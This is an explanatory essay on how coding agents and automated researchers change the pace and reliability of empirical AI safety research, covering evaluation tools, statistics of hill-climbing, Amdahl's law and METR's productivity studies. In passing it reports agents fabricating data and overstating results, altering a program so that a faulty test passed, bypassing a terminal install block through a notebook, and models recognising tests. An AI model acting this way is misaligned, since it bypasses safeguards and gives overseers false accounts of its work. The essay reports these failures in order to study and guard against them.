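# How AI tools change the speed and quality of empirical AI safety research

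## What an empirical AI safety research cycle is, and where AI tools enter it

Empirical AI safety research uses experiments to test claims about how AI systems behave. A researcher may train a language model in a new way and count how often it lies afterwards, or build a monitor for harmful outputs and try to get such outputs past it. Much of this work belongs to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research from conceptual alignment research. He thinks empirical work resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is checked mainly by people thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak check.

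An empirical AI safety research cycle is one pass from a question through design, code, runs, analysis, write-up and review to the next question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides the work of AI companies in much the same way in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). Its six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) contain over sixty tasks, because Epoch AI split any task whose parts AI might take over at very different times.

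One example can illustrate all the stages. A researcher wants to find out whether a change in training makes a small language model less deceptive. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a real project of this type. The project uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want, to make models deceive less in conversation.

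### From one question to the next

A research question has to be specific enough for an experiment to answer, such as "Does training on honest conversations make the model lie less often?" rather than "Is the model honest?" At this stage, researchers mainly lack good ideas and a sense of which ones matter. In *Tips for empirical alignment research* (2024), the alignment researcher Ethan Perez recommends sending ten to a hundred messages to various models in a chat window to see how they behave before writing any training code.

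In the design stage, the researcher turns the question into a procedure, which here requires deciding what counts as a lie. A model that gives a wrong date may not know the right one, so *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) first asks the model each question plainly. It excludes the questions the model gets wrong and counts a reply as a lie only if it contradicts the model's plain answer. But many statements that a speaker knows are false deceive nobody. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that reads human motives into models, uses sarcasm and a game of "Wrong Answers Only" as test cases.

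Any extra training might change how often a model lies, so the researcher should compare the model trained on honest conversations with one trained on ordinary conversations, as well as with the original model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) includes such a control, using Alpaca, a general-purpose training set not designed for honesty. The researcher also has to check that the model is still useful, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never lies. Judgement limits the design stage, because a poor definition of lying will spoil the experiment however well the later stages go.

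The next step is to write the code. One program prepares the training conversations, another trains the model, and a third runs the test questions on it and sorts the replies into honest and deceptive ones. This stage takes engineering time. Perez sets a high bar for speed. He and a collaborator agree on an idea one day, and the collaborator tells him the next day whether it worked. Working fast is especially risky here because, as Liu explains in the blog post *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, a bug in ordinary software usually breaks something visibly, whereas a bug in a safety experiment can look like a finding. For example, if the sorting program counts empty replies as honest, a training change that breaks the model so that it returns only empty replies will seem to have stopped it from lying.

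Experiment runs take computing power and time. Perez advises keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours so they can run overnight. In the morning the researcher looks at the results, decides what to try next, writes the next experiment and starts it. To keep runs that short, Perez suggests using a smaller model or cutting the test set to 1,000 examples or even 300. Two training runs with identical settings can end differently because training involves random choices, so a careful researcher repeats each run with a different random seed (the number that fixes those choices). Each repetition leaves less computing time for other ideas. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which trains models towards honesty and then tests them, pools results from two seeds.

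Suppose the share of lies falls from 40 to 30 per cent. In the analysis, the researcher has to establish whether chance could explain the drop and, if not, what caused it. The model may be lying less, or it may have become evasive, or it may have learned to recognise the test questions and behave well only on those. To find out, the researcher reads replies, plots the data several ways and often runs the experiment again. More computing power helps little here, because the limit is again judgement, along with the patience to doubt a welcome result.

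Perez estimates that writing a paper takes two to four weeks or more. This often involves more than writing prose, because trying to state a claim clearly shows which experiments are missing. Colleagues in the same organisation read the work (internal review), and outside researchers may then assess it for a conference or journal (peer review). Both depend on other people's attention, which is scarce well before there is a paper. Perez considers junior researchers productive when a weekly meeting of 30 or even 60 minutes feels too short to cover all their results.

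This leads to the next question, such as whether the effect survives in a larger model or when the model stands to gain from the lie. By then, the researcher has repeated the overnight loop of writing code, running experiments and looking at the results many times within a single research cycle. A tool that shortens the loop therefore won't necessarily shorten the cycle by the same factor. More generally, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of AI use inside the company, says that as automation advances, the tasks that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, and that computing power may also become a tighter limit.

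### What the scores stand for

How much AI can help at a given stage depends a good deal on whether people can tell if it has done the job. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answers. Writing the program that trains the model is crisp because people can check whether it runs and does what the design specifies. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success, so reasonable experts may disagree about them. An example is judging whether a drop from 40 to 30 per cent means that the model has become less deceptive.

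Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are hard to check when human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many of these. They also warn that tasks which appear crisp contain judgement calls about details. The sorting program in the example looks like plain engineering, but a person or an AI agent has to decide how to sort a reply that is literally true but clearly meant to mislead.

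The percentage of lies is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property the researcher cares about. Every science uses proxies, but safety research relies on them unusually heavily. Someone who wants a model to be better at mathematics can give it mathematics problems, and the score comes close to measuring what they want. Deception researchers worry that a far more capable system might mislead the people in charge of it when a great deal is at stake. They cannot safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they study what they can, which here is a small model and a list of factual questions.

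The behavior an experiment tests can differ considerably from the behavior researchers fear. Researchers can train a model to lie so that they have more lies to study, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that such training may produce only simple deception, closer to a hardcoded reflex than to a strategy. A training change that removes the reflex might not affect strategic deception. Experimenters can narrow this gap but not close it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, for instance, gives the model an incentive to lie instead of an order to lie.

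Once there is a score, a researcher can improve it by hill-climbing, which means trying many changes in turn and building on those that improve the score. In the example, the researcher tries another set of honest conversations, then a longer training run, then a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), and keeps whatever lowers the share of lies. *Censored LLMs* uses a simple form of hill-climbing in its honesty training. It compares several datasets and a range of settings, then evaluates the best choice on a larger test set.

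The second test is needed because the version that scores best in a search does so partly by luck. For example, a researcher might test forty versions of the training change, each producing a model whose true rate of honest answers is 60 per cent. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of a measured rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the forty measurements will be on average about 2.2 standard errors above the true rate, or between 67 and 68 per cent. The researcher would see a gain of more than seven points that came entirely from luck.

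A held-out test guards against this. It stays hidden during the search and is used afterwards to check whether the improvement generalises. On 200 new questions, the lucky version would fall back to 60 per cent on average. *Resisting Harmful Instructions* follows the same principle by tuning its settings on only one half of the data, and *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* evaluates its trained models on situations kept out of training. Held-out questions can expose luck and memorised answers, but if they rest on the same definition of a lie as the old questions, they will not reveal an error in that definition.

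### Three uses of AI

AI can enter this cycle as a source of answers. The researcher asks a chatbot why the training program crashes or how to calculate a standard error, and copies over whatever is useful, but still carries out every step. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dates this way of working at the company to 2023–2025, when staff pasted short pieces of chatbot-written code into their text editors.

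A coding agent does more, because it is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps under a person's direction. The researcher describes the deception experiment in a paragraph or two, and the agent writes the programs, starts the training, reads the error messages, fixes the faults and returns a chart. The researcher chooses the question and the definition of a lie beforehand, and decides what the chart means afterward. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. According to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex went viral in late 2025. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have built also fits in this category, since OpenAI defines it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

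An automated researcher is an AI agent that repeatedly proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little or no human input. If told only to reduce the share of lies, it would choose the training changes, test them, read the results and decide what to try next. Building one was a public goal before the tools existed. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then and gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the plan was to train the automated researcher first, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence.

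The team collapsed before its deadline, and Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

The boundaries between these uses are loose in practice. Epoch AI rates automation task by task on a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3, the AI does large chunks under close direction, and at 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. One project can rate 4 for writing code and 1 for choosing the question, so the claim that AI "did the research" is not very informative without the stage it refers to.

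### Why pace matters to the field

Safety researchers have a pressing reason to want faster tools, because AI companies use the same tools to build more capable models. Carlsmith worries that AI labour will speed up that work enormously while safety work still has to wait for humans, who are slower and scarcer. The humans would then run out of time unless safety turned out to need little labour or developers held capabilities back. Transformer cites an estimate that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities.

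Carlsmith proposes automating safety research too, starting with empirical work because experiments can check it, and then using the added labour to find better ways of checking the rest. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the checks will be reliable, because they expect automated safety research to contain errors that nobody notices. Carlsmith also thinks developers may have to slow down, because even good automated researchers would need time to do the work.

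## Designing, coding and analysing experiments with coding agents

Researchers differ widely in how much of an experiment they hand over to a coding agent. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Anthropic researcher Siddharth Mishra-Sharma (2026) wrote that most scientists using agents still managed each step in conversation. He described a newer practice, in which the scientist specifies an objective and leaves a team of agents to work on it for days. The agents then need a test they can run to measure their progress, and notes that carry over from one session to the next.

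### What the agent has to know

In the experiment on whether honest conversations make a small model lie less, the researcher may know things that aren't written down, for example that a longer training run failed last month or that a colleague distrusts one of the datasets. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of agent use at a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, contrasts research with fixing software, where an agent can often work from the current state of the code. A research project may have no single body of code, and much of its history lies in chat threads, abandoned ideas and intuitions that collaborators have built up over weeks. An agent without that history makes its own choices where the information is missing.

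Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, writes design documents and has agents implement them, which keeps both him and the agent up to date. For the deception experiment, such a document would define what counts as a lie, name the comparison models, set the number of random seeds and state which result would count against the idea.

Agents have been more useful for extending a design than for inventing one. When Anthropic built a testing tool called Petri in 2025, it found that models were weak at devising a test's strategy from scratch but good at turning one description into a set of similar variants. Goodfire was surprised by how good its agents' proposals for follow-up experiments were. Newer models have not obviously closed this gap. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises a study in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of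 unpublished conference submissions. The agents did the engineering competently but made little scientific progress.

### Code that runs and code that is right

Researchers in this field have long prized implementation speed. When Ethan Perez judges potential collaborators, he gives 70 per cent of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, according to Hughes and Perez in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises newcomers to leave implementation entirely to coding agents. BlueDot argues that a newcomer with 30 hours for a project should spend them choosing experiments and learning from surprises, not writing code that an agent could write in minutes.

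Code written by an agent may not carry out the intended experiment. BlueDot advises researchers to ask the same model to summarise the code and to keep questioning it until they feel confident. This is a weak check, because if the model misinterpreted the design when writing the code, its explanation may repeat the error. Liu warns that the human author of such code acts more as a reviewer and understands its edge cases only superficially. He worries most about researchers from other fields, such as sociology or biology, who have little background in software engineering.

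Some bugs are especially likely to be mistaken for findings. *scicode-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting them, lists missing random seeds, faulty cross-validation and data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training. These errors tend to raise scores. People made them long before agents did. A 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan documented leakage errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields.

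Agents introduce mismatches between code and its description. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 code repositories produced by autonomous research agents and found at least one such mismatch in 28 of them. The most common kind, with ten cases, was an implementation that differed in substance from the method in the write-up, followed by leakage with seven. Eight repositories reproduced the reported numbers even though their code did not match the claims, so rerunning the code would not have exposed the problem. These agents worked without human direction, and the rate may well be lower when someone reads the code along the way.

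In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report led from OpenAI, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues describe eight projects in which scientists directed agents to repair, speed up or rewrite research software, mostly in biology. In seven of the eight, people put much of their effort into checking the agents' work. They chose the test data, set the criteria for success and investigated every discrepancy, because the agents' own assessments were not reliable evidence that the work was finished.

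One group had agents rewrite STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic sequence to a reference genome. On 10,000 fragments from yeast, the new version agreed with the old one more than 99.8 per cent of the time, but to get beyond 90 per cent, the contributors had to trace individual fragments through both programs. Another group added new sampling methods to a statistics package. The first versions gave plausible averages, and only further diagnostic tests showed that the code was defective. In a third project, a test wrongly reported an error, and the agent changed the program to pass the test.

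The exception was a program for simulating DNA data. Its owner gave the agent only an initial prompt, and the agent built its own tests and cut the program's running time by 31 per cent. The target was unusually clear, since the new output had to match the old output byte for byte.

The report is limited evidence about speed because Li and colleagues gathered the projects after the fact, did not independently reproduce every result, and relied largely on contributors' impressions of the time saved. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since it sells coding agents. The pattern in the errors is more useful to safety researchers, though not encouraging. Someone rewriting STAR can compare the new program with the old one, but someone testing a new way to reduce deception has no earlier program that gives the right answer. The nearest substitute is to run the sorting program on a few dozen replies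 that people have labelled by hand, including empty replies and statements that are true but misleading.

The form in which agents return their work also matters. Goodfire's most useful change was to give agents access to a notebook, a document that holds code, results and notes together and keeps a large model loaded between steps. An agent can then fix an error by rerunning one step instead of the whole program. Agents using ordinary scripts tended to leave many near-identical files. But notebooks created a security problem, because agents that were blocked from installing software through the terminal sometimes ran the same command through the notebook.

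A reviewer also needs the random seeds and logs of the runs to tell whether the code produced the reported number. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that code had been released for 83 per cent of the systems it covered, but seeds and run records for only 38 per cent.

### Building evaluations

Many safety experiments are evaluations, which measure a model's behaviour on a set of tests. Several free tools automate parts of this work, and most build on *Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute released as open-source software in May 2024.

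An Inspect evaluation has three components. The dataset contains the prompts and their correct answers or grading guidance. The solver produces the model's response, either through a single model call or a longer procedure that may involve tools. The scorer grades the response by comparing text or using another model as a grader. For the deception experiment, the dataset would hold the factual questions, the solver would pose them to the model in conversation, and the scorer would classify each reply as honest or deceptive.

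The researcher or a coding agent writes these components. Inspect then connects them to models from different companies, runs many tests in parallel, isolates any code the tested model writes and logs every conversation. It does not correct a bad definition of a lie, and will apply that definition to every model.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates more of the work. The researcher writes a "seed instruction", a scenario described in ordinary language. In one published example, an AI financial adviser finds a file showing that tomorrow's update will make it favour high-risk investments for every client. A model called the auditor plays the user, invents the files and tools, and talks to the model under test. If a line of questioning fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A third model, the judge, scores the conversation.

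Anthropic first released Petri with 111 seed instructions, which it ran on 14 models. It has since handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that Petri's results do not depend on any AI company. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and a full run typically takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model fees.

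The researcher still has to read some of the conversations. Early auditors asked leading questions, built obviously artificial scenarios or gave up after one refusal. In one set of Anthropic's scenarios, meant to test whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked the model whether any authorities ought to know, so the scenario tested whether the model followed hints instead. Judges occasionally marked conversations as misaligned in cases that the scoring rules excluded. Anthropic improved both the auditor and the judge by rewriting their instructions, but it still recommends checking the judge against a small set of human-reviewed conversations. It also says the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms and work better for comparing models.

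A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so later versions of Petri are designed to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures to make scenarios more realistic. An add-on called Dish runs the tested model with the same standing instructions and surrounding software it has in real use.

Petri is meant to find behaviours, and its companion Bloom is meant to measure how often a known behaviour occurs. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom works out what to look for, invents scenarios, holds the conversations and scores them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025, *Bloom*) used it to build four sets of tests, which they ran on 16 models. They report that conceiving, refining and generating the tests took only a few days.

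They also tested the tool on cases with known answers. They instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, and Bloom separated nine of these models from their ordinary counterparts. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. To check the judge, the team scored 40 conversations by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, where 1 would mean identical ordering. That is strong agreement, but the sample is small and the team had tuned the judge's instructions partly on this model's mistakes.

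Bloom's results can depend heavily on which model interviews the tested model. For one of the odd behaviours, the average scores of the instructed and ordinary models differed by about six points on a ten-point scale with most interviewers, but by only one point with GPT-5. A low score on a Bloom test can therefore mean either that the tested model behaves well or that the interviewer is bad at eliciting the behaviour.

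### Reading what comes back

Agents readily produce charts and summaries. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of such systems, finds them less reliable at identifying statistically meaningful trends, diagnosing failures and designing decisive ablations. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component to see whether the effect depends on it.

Goodfire found that its agents tended to be optimistic about their results. An agent that could not download a dataset made up data and drew the trend it expected. Others described a mediocre score as a "meaningful signal" or built a write-up around the one success in a hundred attempts. Agents also accepted 100 per cent accuracy without question when it was caused by a bug. Goodfire attributes this to the lack of a clear signal like the test suites used in software development. Researchers learn from experience when to accept that an experiment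 found nothing and when a result is too good to be true, but agents have no comparable test for either.

Goodfire's partial remedy was to have a second AI model criticise the first, during the experiment or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code by reading the record of the session. Goodfire gives examples of errors caught this way but doesn't report how often critics catch errors, so it is hard to say how much human checking they can replace.

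Evaluations often produce more pages of transcripts than anyone could read. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute went through 6,390 transcripts from its tests and found refusals by the tested models and faults in the tools they were using. Both can make a model look less capable than it is. The institute later worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, which uses small programs called scanners to search transcripts for such problems.

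In the UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the researcher first reads some transcripts by hand, then decides which concrete signs to look for, writes an Inspect Scout scanner to find them and compares its findings with human labels. If the question is subjective, such as whether a reply was harmful, more than one person may need to label the examples. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* also accepts transcripts from Claude Code, so a researcher can search a coding agent's transcript for, say, the point where it replaced missing data.

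This reading takes time, and Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents. It thinks a backlog of unread work does less harm in research than in software, because an application that nobody understands is hard to change, while an unread experiment doesn't prevent work on related questions. This holds as long as no later experiment builds on the unread one.

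### The parameter-decomposition account

On 29 June 2025 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun published *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* on the forum LessWrong. He described his team's work on parameter decomposition, an attempt to split a neural network's learned numbers into parts that each do an identifiable job. For most of the project, the team repeated one loop. They tried their current method on toy models (very small networks that train quickly) with a range of settings, which is called a parameter sweep. They then used the metrics and charts to think about what might be going wrong, and either ran more sweeps or changed the training method.

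Braun explains why a single enormous sweep would not have made the repetition unnecessary. The team was choosing among more than 20 possible loss functions (the formulas that training tries to minimise) and other details of training. They wanted to know how the settings affected the result and one another, so they usually ran a full grid of combinations instead of searching for the best one. Grids grow quickly. Five settings with four values each require 4⁵, or 1,024, runs, which would take about three weeks on one machine at half an hour per run. People would then have to make sense of 1,024 sets of charts. A commenter under the post doubted that full grids were necessary in principle, and preferred improving his own infrastructure to handing work to agents.

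Braun proposed having a large fleet of agents each go through the loop a few times, because he thought they would drift off course if they continued for longer. AI would select results and ideas for the researchers to review, and the researchers would direct the agents towards promising areas. He expected most of the gain to come from agents running sweeps and reading the results without waiting for a person. He expected the models of the time to be bad at designing new training methods, although their suggestions might still give a researcher a useful idea.

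He estimated that six to twelve months of better tooling, with no improvement in the models, could make this research three to five times faster than it had been a year earlier. He thought the actual speedup in the most recent month or two was perhaps 1.5 to 2 times. He also expected safety research in general to gain more than his own project, which he considered more conceptual than most.

Two months later he added a correction, writing that his work at the time had biased him and that he had generalised too far. The project had since moved from toy models to real ones. Sweeps that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the metrics were less clear. The researchers spent more time thinking about which variants made sense before running anything. For this work he expected 6 to 12 months of tooling improvements to bring a speed-up of only 1.5 to 2 times over the same baseline.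 He stood by his original estimate of three to five times for the toy-model phase. He also still thought he had previously underestimated the gains for safety research overall, though by less than he had claimed in June.

These are one researcher's estimates for tools that did not yet exist, and they concern the models of 2025. The correction is still instructive because the estimate fell by more than half while the research agenda stayed the same. Longer runs left less for a fleet of agents to speed up, and vaguer metrics meant that people had to do the inspection again.

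### Amdahl's law

There is a standard way to calculate how much a faster stage speeds up the whole. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If a share *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up *S* is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, four of them for coding and analysis and six for thinking, waiting for runs and getting feedback. Then *p* is 0.4. If agents make coding and analysis four times faster, those four days become one and the cycle takes seven days, a speed-up of 1/(0.6 + 0.1), or 1.43. Even if agents reduced the four days to nothing, the speed-up would be only 1.67 unless they also shortened the other six days.

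Checking the agent's work reduces the gain. If checking adds a day to the cycle in this example, it takes eight days instead of seven, and the speed-up falls from 1.43 to 1.25.

By the same formula, a project can become three times faster only if agents take over work that filled at least two-thirds of the original time, even if they do it instantly. For a project to become five times faster, that share must be at least 80 per cent. Braun's first estimate therefore implies that sweeps and their inspection took up most of his team's time, which fits his description of the toy-model phase. A speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times requires agents to take over only a third to a half of the original time.

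Amdahl's law assumes that the stages follow one another and that the amount of work stays fixed. A researcher with several projects can work on one while another waits for a training run, and may finish more projects in a year even if each takes as long as before. Researchers may also use the time they save to run more experiments, which doesn't shorten the cycle but may improve the result.

### METR's two-hour simulation

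In early 2026, three METR researchers played a game to find out what would slow them down if agents became much more capable. They pretended to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning the agents would succeed half the time at well-defined tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours. The players kept their actual priorities, and everything else stayed as it was in February 2026. The best real systems at the time had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Kwa, who ran the game, expected 200-hour agents within 12 to 18 months.

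The players wrote in a spreadsheet what they and their imaginary agents were doing in each simulated hour, and Kwa decided whether the agents would have succeeded. Under his rules, the agents had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at a clean 40-hour task, and he used his own judgement for tasks whose results were harder to verify. Two hours of play, including planning and debrief, covered two simulated working days.

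Most players guessed that they had worked three to five times faster than they really could in February 2026, which would mean doing one or two weeks' work in two days. Kwa warns that they may have been too optimistic about how much they would have finished, which would inflate the figure. The rules also set the agents' abilities in advance. The estimate is therefore a guess about an imagined situation, and the players' account of how they spent their time is more informative.

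The players could try an idea almost as soon as they had it. They spent their time understanding the results when a task was easy for the agents, and checking the work when it was near the limit of what the agents could do. By the second day, one player was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. An agent could do perhaps 200 hours' worth of human work overnight, but only on a suitable task such as improving a well-defined metric, so the players had to arrange their projects to have such a task ready each evening.

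Kwa then sketched a possible timeline for a future METR paper on whether several AI systems could secretly sabotage research together. An agent writes the tests in three hours, a job that he thinks would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. Running them on public models takes five days, and human contractors need six days to validate some of the results. The team waits ten days for access to an unreleased model. Internal review takes five days at first and three more later, and the model's developer takes 14 days to review the findings. Some steps overlap, and the whole project takes about 42 days. The agents work for only about eight hours of that time so, by Amdahl's law, making them infinitely fast would speed up the project by less than one per cent.

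Kwa expects researchers to adapt, for example by running several projects at once or starting long experiments before they know whether they will need them. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested having agents predict survey results or a particular reviewer's comments. A researcher could then improve a draft before sending it out and make better use of each round of real feedback.

Cunningham also compared his role to that of a professor who runs a laboratory. He thinks many professors lack the time to follow detailed statistical arguments, so their students have little incentive to check them, and the laboratory can end up producing superficial papers. He is less worried about this with agents because having them check the work takes little effort. The experience of Li and colleagues suggests more caution, since their contributors could not rely on the agents' own assessments and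 people had to review the checks as well as the code.

### Prototypes before plans

When an experiment takes a week to build, a researcher has good reason to think hard about whether it is worth building. Coding agents weaken that reason by making experiments faster to build. Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who used to explore a new idea by building a rough version himself or asking a student to run a short trial. The researcher can now get a first answer with Claude Code and a few days of computing time, without taking up anyone else's time.

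Coding agents allow a wider search. In METR's game, agents could build the best three ideas in parallel, so it no longer made sense to implement only the best one, although parallel work was harder to track. Goodfire sometimes gives several agents the same open question because they tend to try different approaches. It treats agreement between them as a form of replication. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent research groups, because agents running on the same model may make the same mistake.

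The drawback is that researchers think less before the first run. Kwa observed that the players in his game had no time to develop an idea before their agents implemented it, whereas they might otherwise have spent days on it. Some of that time would have gone into decisions that are best made before the results arrive. For example, researchers who write the sorting program themselves have to define a lie before they know which definition favours the new training method. If an agent chooses the definition and returns a finished chart, they can still change the definition, but they now know how each change would affect the result.

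Trying more variants also increases the apparent gain that chance alone can produce. In the earlier example, a search through forty equally good versions produced an illusory gain of more than seven points. With four hundred versions, it would be about ten points. Contributors to the OpenAI field report guarded against a similar problem by fixing their tolerances before evaluating the results where they did not expect an exact match. In the deception experiment, the researcher can likewise write down the definition of a lie, the size of drop that would matter and the held-out test before the agent's first run.

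## How much faster researchers work

When coding agents make experiments easy to build, researchers also build things they would never have made by hand. A researcher can then do two weeks' worth of work in one week but get little more of value done. Published figures for AI's effect on research range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold gain, partly because they measure different things.

### Speed uplift and value uplift

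Suppose a safety researcher works 40 hours a week. Building an interactive dashboard for her results by hand would take ten hours and help the project about as much as two hours of experiments, so she never builds one. With a coding agent, she can build a dashboard ten times faster, in one hour, which makes it worth doing. She now builds five a week and spends the other 35 hours on experiments.

Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 35 + 5 × 10 = 85 hours. Her speed uplift, which is how many times longer the same tasks would take without AI, is 85/40, or about 2.1. The work is worth as much as 35 + 5 × 2 = 45 hours of experiments, compared with 40 before. Her value uplift, which is how many times more valuable AI makes her total work, is only 45/40, or about 1.1.

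METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) adds another measure, uplift on old tasks, which is how much faster someone could do the work they did before AI. For this researcher it is exactly 1, because she built no dashboards before AI and the agent does not help with her experiments. Value uplift should lie between uplift on old tasks and speed uplift. Uplift on old tasks leaves out the benefit of moving time to work that AI speeds up, while speed uplift counts each dashboard as ten hours saved, although she would never have spent ten hours building one without AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives this ordering from a model in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. The ordering holds if people know how much AI speeds up each task and allocate their time accordingly, but METR warns that it can reverse when they don't.

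METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR, including redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check and building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

### METR's randomised trials

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). According to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, forecasts of the speed-up had ranged from 24 to 40 per cent. Even after finishing, the developers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

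The measured slowdown is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. The gap of about 40 percentage points between people's estimates of their speed and the measured results still matters, because most later figures are based on such estimates.

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new recruits 4 per cent less time (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

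METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

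The recorded times also had problems. Developers who used several agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some developers never finished tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the trial very weak evidence about how much more.

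In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. TFD found a speedup of 6 per cent across the whole sample and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones that gained most, which raised the estimate to about 20 per cent. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, but a missing task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two may not resemble any task in the sample.

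Neither trial studied safety researchers. Both timed individual software tasks, so they also say little about choosing a question or interpreting a result.

### Transcripts from seven METR staff

Trials become more expensive as people grow less willing to work without AI, so METR tried using records of ordinary work. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. METR's work includes building tests of AI systems and studying how agents evade monitoring, so what these seven people do is much closer to empirical safety research than the work of the developers in the trials.

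Deng had GPT-5 read condensed transcripts and estimate how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. She told it to leave out failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. She estimated how long the staff had worked by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. She then divided the first figure by the second to get the time savings, which ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another.

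Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because they cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code. In her example, someone who spends four hours coding with a fourfold saving and four hours in meetings with none has an overall figure of 2.5, not 4. The figures also include Cadillac tasks. One staff member reviewed eight code changes and judged that about three and a half would not have happened without AI. Those made up about 47 per cent of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

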